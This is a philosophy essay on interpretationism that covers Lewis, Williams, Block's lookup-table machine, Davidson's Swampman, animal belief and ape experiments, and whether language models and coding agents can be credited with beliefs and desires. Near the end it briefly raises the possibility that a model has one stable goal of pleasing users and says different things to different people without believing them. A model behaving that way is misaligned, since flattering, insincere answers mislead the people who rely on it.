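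Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that naturalness was only one factor among several in Lewis's theory, although critics often treat it as the core, and that Lewis used it mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. This makes the theory more plausible, since it does not assign thoughts about natural properties to someone whose behaviour suggests other thoughts. But it does not explain why a property's naturalness should make it easier to think about. Lewis's main reason for the constraint was that the problem of interpretation has no solution without it, and a defender of indeterminacy can accept that it has none.

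### Williams's appeal to good reasons

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, explains representation in three stages. First, a person's perceptions and intentions get their contents from their functions. For example, a perception represents something round and red if its function is to respond to such things. Second, the person's beliefs and desires are those that make her most rational, given her perceptions and what she is disposed to do. Third, words get their meanings from conventions that connect them with beliefs.

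Williams holds that being rational includes responding to good reasons as well as being consistent. In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz gives the example of Sally, who moves out of the path of a rock thrown by an enemy. We could say she wants the rock to hit her, thinks it is flying away, and believes she will magically bring it back by moving. These attitudes are coherent and explain her movement, but nothing she has seen gives her a reason for those beliefs, and she has no reason to want the pain. If instead she believes the rock is coming and wants to avoid it, she has good reasons for both.

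The same principle explains the preference for natural contents. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that very unnatural properties cannot feature in genuine explanations. If Sally framed her hypotheses in terms of grue, she would be responding badly to her evidence. This is an advance on Lewis, because charity now explains why naturalness matters.

Imogen Dickie objects to Williams's theory by imagining a world in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, an invisible demon is hitting them with a tennis racket as it pleases. Neither redness nor any contrived substitute for it explains anything in that world, so Williams seems to have no ground for saying that Sally is thinking about redness. He replies that her hypothesis is false but still a good explanation of what she has seen. This reply requires him to hold that a property is equally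 fit for use in explanations in every possible world. It gives the right verdict about Sally, but it brings his theory back close to Lewis's fixed distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that good reasons help to determine what people think. We can easily imagine someone with no morals, and almost as easily someone who expects the future to be unlike the past, but it is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. This is good evidence that coherence matters more than good reasons, but it does not refute Williams, who can accept that a person who regularly bets against experience has strange expectations. Kurt's case is different because nothing he does supports the perverse wish for his sister over the ordinary one.

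Chalmers has another way to exclude such wishes. If a mental symbol means "one metre apart" when Sally looks at two stones, it should mean the same when she uses it to think about places she cannot see. Likewise, if Kurt uses one mental symbol for his sister's prospering now and after his death, we have no justification for giving it a different meaning when he thinks about the time after he dies. But whether he uses one symbol for both depends on how his mind works internally.

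### Block's machine

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose inner workings seem to matter a great deal. Its makers choose a maximum length for a typed conversation, such as an hour. For everything a judge might type at each point in that hour, they store in a table one reply that makes sense given the whole conversation so far. The machine only matches strings of letters, looking up the conversation to date in the table and printing the reply stored beside it. If it prints that it grew up by the sea, and the judge asks ten minutes later whether it can swim, the stored answer will fit what it printed before, because the makers chose it to be consistent when they wrote the table.

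Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had just 1,000 things to say at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But the argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle.

A typed conversation also leaves out the surroundings, which Davidson's interpreter relies on. We can supply them by imagining a robot with a table for every series of signals its sensors might receive. It says "Es regnet" when rain falls on it, and takes an umbrella whenever Kurt would. The argument then runs:

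1. The robot is disposed to behave exactly as Kurt does in every situation.
2. If a thing's behaviour in its surroundings settles what it believes, then the robot believes whatever Kurt believes.
3. The robot believes nothing.
4. So a thing's behaviour in its surroundings does not settle what it believes.

Most philosophers accept the third premise, though someone could reject it because we have no reliable intuitions about a table larger than the Earth. The way the robot works supports the premise. When Kurt learns that his umbrella is broken, that one piece of information affects whether he goes out, what he buys and what he tells his sister. The robot has a separate, unconnected entry for each of these occasions.

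The argument refutes the view that behaviour is enough for belief, but not every form of interpretationism. Interpretation could still determine what a creature's inner states are about, provided the creature has inner states of the right sort. Davidson held that beliefs cause actions, so he could say the robot has no beliefs because it has no states that work together to produce its actions as beliefs do. But he would then have to admit that an interpreter who knew everything about the robot's behaviour and surroundings could still fail to realise that it had no beliefs.

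Lewis was better placed, because his physical facts included what goes on inside Karl. According to Elliott, Lewis later thought his 1974 paper too behaviouristic, and he took beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that a state gets its content from the role it normally plays in creatures of the same kind. If, in all other pocket calculators of a given model, a certain electronic state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17, it means the same in a faulty one, even if its effects there are unusual. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl considered alone would not include that belief.

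Williams's book goes further and requires a separate inner state for each basic belief. Pautz (2021) objects that this excludes too much. He imagines an early human and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions, but the twin's behaviour comes from a network that does not divide into one state per belief. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, he surely believes that something red and round is there. Pautz also supposes that someone's inner symbols for red and green swap for ten seconds without changing the person's experiences or dispositions. Williams's theory seems to imply that the person has wildly false beliefs about colours during that time without noticing.

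In his reply, Williams accepts that he must revise his theory to allow for believers like the twin, but he denies that inner workings are irrelevant. He thinks a creature with all of Sally's conscious experiences and behaviour would be "as dumb as a toaster" if a giant table linked the experiences to the behaviour. Both philosophers seem to be right about their own examples. The network and the table both lack a separate state for each belief, but in a network one piece of information can affect many different actions. Requiring something like this of believers would exclude the robot and allow the twin.

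Facts about a real person's inner workings can also help us choose between interpretations. Kurt leaves his umbrella at home when rain is forecast, either because he ignores forecasts or because he likes leaving it behind. If the forecast never reaches the part of his brain that makes the choice, he probably ignores forecasts. But no brain scan could show by itself that a state which usually keeps him dry is a desire to be dry, rather than a desire to be wet that always misfires. The interpreter still needs charity for that. Nor could we use a scan to decide whether to interpret Vera's word by her own habits or by her community's. And a mental symbol for Rome is as easy to reinterpret as the spoken word "Rome".

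### Swampman

Davidson's own example of something that behaves like a believer without being one has ordinary inner workings. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and greets Davidson's friends in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

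Davidson thought that there was one. Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them. He also can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he did not learn the word from houses or from people who talked about them. Davidson went on to say that he did not see how Swampman could mean anything at all, or have any thoughts. The reasoning follows from his account of how basic beliefs get their contents:

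1. What a word or a basic belief is about depends on the speaker's past dealings with objects and with other people.
2. Swampman has no past.
3. So his words and inner states are not about anything.

If this is right, an interpreter who considered only what Swampman is now disposed to do would credit him with a lifetime of beliefs that he doesn't have. The evidence would therefore have to include the past. This is consistent with Davidson's claim that meaning is public, because anyone in the swamp could have seen what happened. Marcia Cavell, Davidson's widow, explains in her introduction to his essays that he held that meaning something requires "a history of engagement with others and with objects in the world".

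A more ordinary example from Lewis makes part of this convincing. Fred and Ted have each heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine, but the two towns are at opposite ends of the earth. Even if the two men said the same things and had exactly similar brains, Fred's belief would be about the town in Victoria and Ted's would be about the other one, because of where each got the name.

The claim that a creature without a history has no thoughts at all goes much further. Suppose Swampman steps out of the way of a bus on his first afternoon. Davidson would have done so because he saw it coming and wanted to live. Swampman moves because of the same processes in the same kind of brain, so it seems arbitrary to accept the explanation for one and reject it for the other. We could say that he begins to have thoughts later, as he deals with people and things, but this would still mean he had none when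 he avoided the bus.

Davidson compared having a thought about something with being sunburned. Skin is sunburned only if the sun burned it, though a lamp could leave another patch in exactly the same state. The comparison shows how two people could be alike inside but think different things. But skin burned by a lamp is still burned, which suggests that Swampman has something very like belief, even if he has no beliefs about Davidson's friends.

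Lewis's theory allows for this. He distinguished the beliefs that ordinary sentences report, which may depend on what a person has met or heard of, from belief in a narrower sense, which depends on brain states and their causal roles. If Swampman counts as one of our kind, he presumably has beliefs in the narrower sense, such as the false belief that he has met the man in front of him before.

Williams has to agree with Davidson on much of this, because on his theory perceptions get their contents from functions, and functions may depend on a creature's history. He considers a copy of Sally that comes together by chance in a world without other living things. Pautz thinks that an experience just like Sally's experience of a tomato would give the copy a reason to believe that something round and red is there. Williams denies this, because the copy's perceptual system has no function and so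 is not supposed to respond to anything. He admits that it takes him some effort to resist seeing content in the copy's experience. The dispute is about whether experience represents the world by its own nature. Neither chance duplicate can settle that, because people's judgements about the duplicates depend on which view they already hold.

A speaker's history would rule out the interpretation on which Fred is thinking of Ted's town, and it may help with Vera. If she learned "blue" from a parent who used it for emeralds, she is more likely to mean something unusual by the word than to have an unusual belief, though her wish to speak as others do would still be some evidence for the unusual belief. We could also learn from the villager's history whether people taught him "maku" by pointing to hot foreheads or by telling stories about curses. If they did both, he is as hard to interpret as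 before.

Kurt learned the word "Rome" from people who had dealings with the city. That is a reason to reject the theory on which the word refers to a patch of sea, but only if a word has to refer to what caused its use, and Davidson did not think single words had to meet any such test. Kurt's past does not help with his perverse wish or with grue. The future in which his sister prospers or is ruined has not yet affected him, and every emerald that ever led him to say "grün" was both grue and green.

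## Animals and other creatures without language

Kurt's interpreter relies on the sentences he accepts and prefers, but a dog accepts and prefers none. Yet we often explain what dogs do by what they believe. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would say the dog believes the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

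In *Thought and Talk*, where the dog has chased a squirrel, Davidson (1975) admitted that it is easy to credit the dog with such a belief, but he also felt that doing so smacks of anthropomorphism. He returned to the case in *Rational Animals* (1982). Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight and also the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson asked which of these the dog believes the cat went up. For a person these would be separate beliefs, but he found it hard to make sense of the question about a dog. He held that only creatures with a language have beliefs or any other propositional attitudes. (He added that he saw no reason to be less kind to the others.)

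### Fine distinctions and networks of belief

The question about the oak suggests an argument:

1. Beliefs are finely distinguished, so believing that the cat went up the oak differs from believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight.
2. A creature has a belief only if something about the creature settles which of these finely distinguished beliefs it has.
3. Only speech could settle this.
4. So a creature that cannot speak has no beliefs.

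We might try to avoid the problem by saying that the dog believes *of* the oak, however it thinks of it, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must then have some way of thinking of the oak, and he doubted that it could even think of it as a tree. This leads to an argument from holism:

1. A belief about a tree, like the belief about the gun in the drawer, requires many others, for example that trees grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn.
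2. Only a very complex pattern of behaviour could reveal so many beliefs, and only creatures with language show such a pattern.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs about trees, and the same reasoning applies to cats and everything else.

The third premise of the argument from fine distinctions is too strong, because we can test some of the distinctions without speech. For example, we can let the dog see the cat climb the maple. If the dog still runs to the oak, it is probably just going to the tree the cat climbed last time. We can also leave the oak's age out of the dog's belief if the dog never responds differently to old and young trees. An interpreter had similar grounds for leaving arithmetic out of Kurt's belief about snow.

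Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, also finds a gap in the logic. Beliefs and sentences may both be finely distinguished, but this shows that beliefs require sentences only if nothing else could be so finely distinguished. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought that creatures think in an inner code, which an animal could have without being able to speak.

The argument from holism also proves less than Davidson wanted. A dog may have no beliefs about soil or fire but still expect cats to run away, to climb, and to smell the same tomorrow. These expectations would form a smaller network than ours, and the dog's idea of a cat would be poorer as a result. Davidson conceded that these two arguments suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

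Davidson also had to explain why attributing beliefs to animals is so useful. He imagined someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will do it. This may be the best explanation the person has, but Davidson knew it was wrong because he knew that the desire and the beliefs belonged to the missile's designers. The example shows that a useful explanation can be false. But nobody designed the dog to catch cats, and Davidson admitted that many animals behave far more like us than missiles do.

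Roskies argues that an interpretationist needs a special reason to exclude animals. If having beliefs just means being interpretable as having them, and we can interpret the dog, then the dog should count as a believer. She adds that animals often do well by the standards of decision theory, since many studies have found that their choices about where to look for food are close to the best possible. Davidson's reason for excluding animals was a third argument, which he thought much stronger than the others.

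### The coin in the pocket

The argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, is short:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson defended the second premise by considering surprise. Suppose you believe you have a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. You stop believing you have one, but Davidson thought surprise requires more. You must also notice the contrast between what you believed and what you now believe, and so come to believe that your earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, and to have it you need the concept of belief. A creature without the concept could be startled but not surprised. Davidson then claimed that anyone with the stock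 of beliefs that any single belief requires must be open to surprises of this kind.

That last claim is doubtful, because you could believe that the coin is in your pocket, look, and then believe that your pocket is empty, without ever thinking about your earlier belief. Davidson would reply that a state which is simply replaced by another is not yet a belief. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he denied that this gives them the concept of a cat. To have that concept, a mouse would have to understand that it could mistake something else for a cat. This reasonably distinguishes a sophisticated kind of thought, but someone who thinks that the dog has beliefs could accept the distinction and say that the dog's beliefs are of a simpler kind.

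To support the third premise, Davidson argued that two people who talk to each other must have the idea of a shared world. They can disagree only if they have the same claim in mind and understand that one of them may be wrong about it. This shows that language is sufficient for having the concept of belief, but the premise requires that language be necessary for it, and Davidson wrote that he did not know how to show that. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of both premises "overly compressed and unconvincing", and finds that later arguments by the philosopher Roger Fellows do not repair it.

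Davidson offered an analogy rather than a proof. If you were bolted to the ground, you could tell which direction a tree was in but often not how far away it was. To work out the distance, you would need to move to a second position and find where the two lines of sight cross. He thought a second person gives us our idea of an objective world in a similar way.

### Which cause a response is about

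Davidson developed triangulation in later essays to settle which link in a causal chain a response is about, the same problem as with the person looking at a lion. His example is a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. The dog would also salivate if someone stimulated the right nerves directly. The nerve stimulation even seems a better candidate than the bell for what the response is about, since the bell produces the response only if nothing interferes on the way.

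Davidson says we choose the bell because we naturally group its ringings together and also find the dog's responses to them similar. We could hardly say what the patterns in the dog's nerves have in common except that bells cause them. Similarly, a child learning to say "table" groups tables together, as we do, and the sounds the child makes on seeing one strike us as alike. If we draw one line from the child to the cause of its response and another from ourselves to the cause of ours, the lines meet at the table.

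Davidson thought that without a second creature there would be no fact about what a child is responding to, so his claim is not only about how we could find out. He also thought that the second creature makes error possible. Certain monkeys give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and others that hear a call react appropriately, perhaps without having seen the animal. If a monkey hears the eagle call and there is no eagle, its expectation fails.

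Even so, Davidson denied that these monkeys have thoughts. He held that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for thought, because each creature must also know that the other has the same object in mind. He believed that only creatures that talk to each other can know this.

It is not obvious that two creatures are needed to settle the cause of a response. A dog can hear, see and smell the same cat from different places, and the patterns in its nerves are very different each time. Likewise, in Davidson's analogy, a person who can walk about can find the distance to a tree alone. Davidson would answer that the dog's responses count as similar only because somebody finds them similar. But if an observer is enough for that, we can be the observer for any dog.

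Roskies also objects that nothing in triangulation requires speech rather than some other joint activity, and that a creature cannot get its idea of an external world from another creature unless it already sees that other creature as part of the external world. Davidson can answer the second objection, because he thought that creatures triangulate before they have any ideas at all. The first is harder to answer, so the case for language still depends on the concept of belief.

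### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies charges that Davidson's argument seems sound only because "concept of belief" can mean several things:

- In a demanding sense, it means understanding that others can represent the world wrongly, and what might mislead them. Psychologists test this by showing a child someone who puts an object away and leaves. The object then moves, and the child has to say where the person will look for it.
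- In an undemanding sense, it means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be.
- In an intermediate sense, it means being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others, without everything that the demanding sense requires.

The second premise looks false in the demanding sense. According to most developmental psychologists, children do not pass the standard test until about four, but at two or three they already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". Some studies with less verbal tests suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, the third premise is false instead.

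Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he meant it in the undemanding sense. Roskies thinks the third premise then fails, because infants show surprise. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

This evidence is weaker than Roskies suggests. The infants' longer look shows that they expected two toys, but they may have been startled, in Davidson's sense, without thinking that they had been wrong. But she is right that Davidson has to choose one sense and keep to it. The undemanding sense suits him best, and it makes the third premise testable on animals.

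### Experiments with apes

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted the false-belief test for 15 bonobos, 19 chimpanzees and 7 orangutans. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as they watched videos of an actor who saw where an object was. The object then moved without his knowledge. When he came to look for it, the apes reliably looked towards the place where he wrongly believed it was, although they knew it was no longer there.

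The apes might only have learned that people search where they last saw something. In a follow-up, *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, Kano (2019) gave apes experience of a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Close up, some apes found that they could see through it, while others could not. All of them then watched an actor go behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes who had found it solid expected him to search in the wrong place. They could not have learned this from how the actor behaved, so they seem to have worked out what he could see. A Davidsonian can still say that the apes keep track of what people have seen and where they will go without thinking that anyone is mistaken.

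Bonobos have also helped a partner who lacked information. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three males, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from Townrow while a second person put a grape or a piece of cereal under one of three cups. Townrow could see which cup only some of the time, but he always looked at the cups, asked where the treat was, and waited ten seconds before choosing. If Townrow found the treat, the bonobo got it. The bonobos pointed more when Townrow had not seen where it was hidden.

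This bears on triangulation, because an ape and a human attend to the same cup and the ape directs the human to it without speech. But only three animals were tested, and Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. Kanzi had also learned to communicate with printed symbols, so he is a poor example of a creature without anything like language. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that larger groups of apes without relevant experience did not adjust their pointing in this way, and suspects that only humans have the ability. In any case, the bonobos needed only to recognise that Townrow had not seen the treat, which is less than recognising that he had a false belief.

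The concept of belief also involves recognising one's own mistakes. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. In the first experiments, a chimpanzee got evidence that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box, then got evidence for the other box and could choose again. The evidence was either weak (hearing food rattle) or strong (seeing the food).

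Suppose, for illustration, that hearing a box rattle makes it 3 times as likely to hold the food, and seeing food in it makes it 30 times as likely. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle on the left and then sees food on the right should switch, because the odds are now 30 to 3, or 10 to 1, in favour of the right. If it sees food on the left first and then hears a rattle on the right, it should stay, because the same odds favour the left. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports five experiments, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, in which the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other, or between two thirds and three quarters of the time.

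A creature could do this by adding up the evidence for each box, without any thought about its own beliefs. A later experiment is harder to explain that way. As Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes it, the chimpanzees heard something bouncing around in one box, which usually meant an apple. The experimenter then took out a stone, and they immediately chose the other box. They had to connect the stone with the noise and stop treating the noise as a sign of food. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, finds this very hard to explain "without appealing to some notion of reflection". A Davidsonian could answer that the chimpanzees were thinking about what had made the noise, not about what they had believed when they heard it.

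That answer is less convincing for an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues (2022), reported in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes the design. Apes and children chose between two boxes, one of which held a larger reward. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show a second view through lenses, which could make the rewards look larger or smaller than they were. If the second view conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds peeked in from the top before deciding, but three-year-olds did not. The apes first checked the box they had originally chosen. The researchers take this to mean that the apes knew what they believed and realised that either view could be wrong.

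In another part of the study, a partner saw the rewards and pointed to the other box. Children of both ages tended to check again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Davidson thought that we get the idea of error from other creatures' reactions. If the apes' checking shows that they have this idea, they seem able to apply it without a partner, and they probably didn't learn it from one, since they ignored the partner's disagreement. A defender of Davidson will say that the apes checked only because they were uncertain which reward was larger.

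Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found that chimpanzees that had guessed which cup held food were more willing to swap that cup for a smaller but certain reward than those that had watched someone hide the food. Uncertainty may also explain this result. If the food is worth 3 to a chimpanzee and the certain reward is worth 2, it should keep a cup it is sure of, but swap one it thinks has an even chance of holding the food, since that cup is worth only 1.5. This explanation requires the chimpanzee to have a credence of one half, but not to think about its credence or about being wrong.

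None of these experiments proves that apes have the concept of belief. But if a Davidsonian explains each result by crediting apes with expectations, degrees of confidence and a sense of what counts as evidence for what, then apes have much of what an interpreter looks for in Kurt. The only reason left to deny that these states are beliefs would be Davidson's second premise, that believers must have the concept of belief, and the experiments don't support that premise.

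### A coarser interpretation

Davidson gave a better reply in *The Emergence of Thought*, where he observed that we have many ways to describe mindless nature and a vocabulary for describing thinkers, but no good way to describe what lies between them. On this view, it is an exaggeration to say that a chimpanzee believes the apple is in the box, but we have no more accurate description.

This comes close to the position of Hans-Johann Glock, who holds that animals can have simple thoughts. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, quotes his judgement that Davidson's arguments point towards "a modified intermediate position" rather than a complete denial of animal thought. Couto reads Davidson as claiming only that we could never confirm that animals think. But Davidson wrote plainly that dogs do not have beliefs. An interpretationist also has little room for such doubts, since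 on that view a belief exists only if a fully informed interpreter could find it.

If animals have simple thoughts, an interpreter has to find them without speech. She can learn a good deal from their choices. By offering a chimpanzee various cups and rewards, she could estimate how much it wants a grape and how confident it is about each cup, much as Ramsey did with bets. But she has to describe the options in her own words. The chimpanzee may think of the grape as being under the left cup, under the cup nearest the door, or where the man's hand was. She can rule out some of these descriptions by moving the cups or using a different person. Others will fit everything the chimpanzee does equally well, and she will have no sentences to help her choose between them. She should therefore expect more ties between interpretations than she found with Kurt.

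Davidson suggested that the more ways there are of representing someone's language in ours, the less that language can express. He extended his comparison with temperature to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. Any other ten increasing numbers would do as well, so we can use the scale to say that diamond is harder than quartz, but we can't compare the sizes of differences as we can with temperatures.

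Davidson doubted that a scheme this coarse could amount to thought. He placed the beginning of thought at languages that have words for "all" and "some", because he found only in those languages positive evidence that speakers ascribe properties to objects. But he added that we need not be dogmatic about where it begins. Ties alone are no reason to say that an animal has no beliefs, since Kurt's interpretations had ties as well. On every good interpretation, Malcolm's dog wants the cat, expects to find it up the oak, and will leave the oak if it sees the cat in the maple. The interpretations differ over whether the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, as a thing that cats climb, or just as the place where the cat went. An interpreter can say that the dog expects to find the cat there without settling how it thinks of the oak.

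## Whether computers and language models can be interpreted as believers

Someone interpreting a chatbot has any number of sentences to go on but perhaps no other behaviour, whereas a dog provides plenty of actions but no sentences. In two essays from 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson considered whether computers could think. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not, but he thought it would need much more than the ability to answer well.

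### What typed answers leave out

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Davidson agreed with Turing that what a machine is made of should not matter. He wrote that if his friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of.

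Davidson simplified Turing's test by leaving out the person, since a machine might think and still be easy to tell from a human being. Suppose the machine answers in what looks like English. The grammar is right, and the answers fit the questions and one another. This can hardly be an accident, so somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible, but it may be the programmer's. A programmer could connect words with other words, so that "Which animals bark?" leads to "dogs", without connecting the machine's word "dogs" to any dogs. The machine would then mean nothing by its answer, even though the answer itself has a meaning.

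The interrogator therefore has to find out what the machine's words are about, and typed messages do not show her this. Davidson objected that the test hides too much of what can be observed, not that it looks only at outward behaviour. The interrogator should be able to watch the machine among the things it talks about and see how its answers change when those things change, just as Kurt's interpreter can see when it is raining.

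Davidson thought that even this might not be enough. A camera and a program could make a machine print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view, and the machine might still know nothing about dogs. He compared it with a person who learned the word "dog" only from "cogs", a different kind of creature that looks exactly like a dog. When this person sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson denied thoughts to Swampman for a similar reason. We have to investigate a machine's history, though we can usually take a person's for granted.

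### The flight timetable

In the second essay, Davidson asked what we would have to add to a computer before it could think. His example is a computer that stores an airline timetable. Asked about Flight 19 from Turin to London, it replies that the plane departs at half past eight every Tuesday morning. We learn this from the computer, but the computer does not know it, because it does not know what flights are, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Someone could add these facts, but the facts would need many others to support them. Davidson thought that until a machine has much of the basic information people have, we can say it contains representations of facts but not that it believes them.

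He said the same about desires. A chess computer aims to win only in a metaphorical sense. To want to win, it would need to understand what winning is in any activity, and to have other desires that could compete with this one.

Davidson also denied that we could settle the matter by reading the program, which specifies how the machine turns some symbols into others but not what the symbols are about. Someone who built a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person could know everything about its construction and still not know what it was thinking. To find out, they would have to interpret it as they would anyone else.

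We can draw four conditions from the two essays, although Davidson did not list them this way:

- Breadth: the machine has a great many connected beliefs and desires.
- Causal contact: many of its words respond to the things they are about.
- Learning history: it has learned from such contact, rather than having the right responses installed.
- Interaction: an interpreter can observe it responding to her and to things that she can also observe.

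Davidson thought that thinking comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child, so a machine might meet these conditions only in part.

### Breadth

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. They then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that disputes over whether such models have humanlike abilities or merely match patterns stem from deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

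Davidson's timetable objection has little force against current models. A chatbot can explain what a flight is and where Turin is, and can work out that someone who arrives on Wednesday has missed Tuesday's plane. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a similar example. A model that is told Lu is a professor of French history, and then asked about Lu, may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French.

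Othello-GPT, a much narrower model, shows why breadth matters. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take this as evidence that the network represents the board. Davidson could agree and still deny that the network believes anything about the board, because it lacks the concept of a game.

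It is less clear how coherent a chatbot's many answers are. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a puzzle that involves the concept of belief, which Davidson thought every believer must have. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. They were also sensitive to context. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

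The researchers then asked each model what a speaker, Robin, could say given her beliefs and evidence, and what she might believe given what she had said. The answers did not match. When Robin had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, the models answered that she could say only that it was not raining. Yet they also judged that someone in her position might utter Moore's absurd sentence. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

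This mismatch does not show that the models lack the concept of belief, since a philosophy student might also remember the rule and apply it without thinking about Robin. The test also did not include the most capable models. But an interpreter who wanted to credit the tested models with a firm grasp of what belief is would have to explain the mismatch.

The best evidence that language models have desires comes from agents, which are models connected to tools such as code editors and web browsers. A coding agent can break a request into steps, write a program, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that it believes a certain function is faulty and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein find this competence hard to dismiss but give three reasons for caution: the agent's goals come from the user, it starts each session without memories, and its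 training may have produced a mix of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

The first reason is weak on its own, because employees also get their tasks from other people. But employees also want other things, such as to be paid and to go home, and Davidson thought a desire needs competing desires. The second reason applies less to products that save notes between sessions, and even a person who forgot each day's events could have beliefs.

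The third is more serious, because small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them. An interpreter should be wary of the second reply, since she could use it to explain away any answer unless she could predict what would please each user. The first is more promising, though it makes some beliefs very short-lived. Others, such as the belief that Turin is in Italy, would appear in almost every conversation.

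### Causal contact

A chatbot that receives only text does not respond to rain. If a user types that it is raining in Turin, the chatbot's answers change, but they change in the same way if the user is lying. An interpreter who looked for what correlates with the chatbot's acceptance of "It is raining in Turin" would find reports of rain.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them. It has never seen anything on the islands. Bender and Koller argue that when one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot understand what the message is about.

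Goldstein and Levinstein reply that contact can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because falling pressure causes both. A clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also point out that many models now take images as well as text, and some control robots. One such system, PaLM-E, could fetch a bag of potato chips from a counter on request.

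Davidson's remarks support both sides. He wrote that a thought about squid must somehow trace back to squid, which would allow someone to learn about them from books. But he also thought that nobody understands a language without many connections between words and experience. A person who reads about squid already knows from experience what water and eyes are. A model trained only on text has learned all its words the way that reader learned about squid, so it meets Davidson's first condition but not his second.

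Cameras help with things that a model can see, and coding agents have direct contact with files, programs and error messages. If an agent reports a mistake in line 40 of a file, the mistake helped cause the report, and the agent will normally stop reporting it once someone corrects the line. We therefore have better grounds for attributing to an agent beliefs about the code it is working on than beliefs about squid.

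### Learning history

Davidson worried about machines whose programmers had installed the right responses. Language models instead acquire their responses through training. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this process to natural selection, because training preserves weights that reduce errors, much as evolution preserves useful traits.

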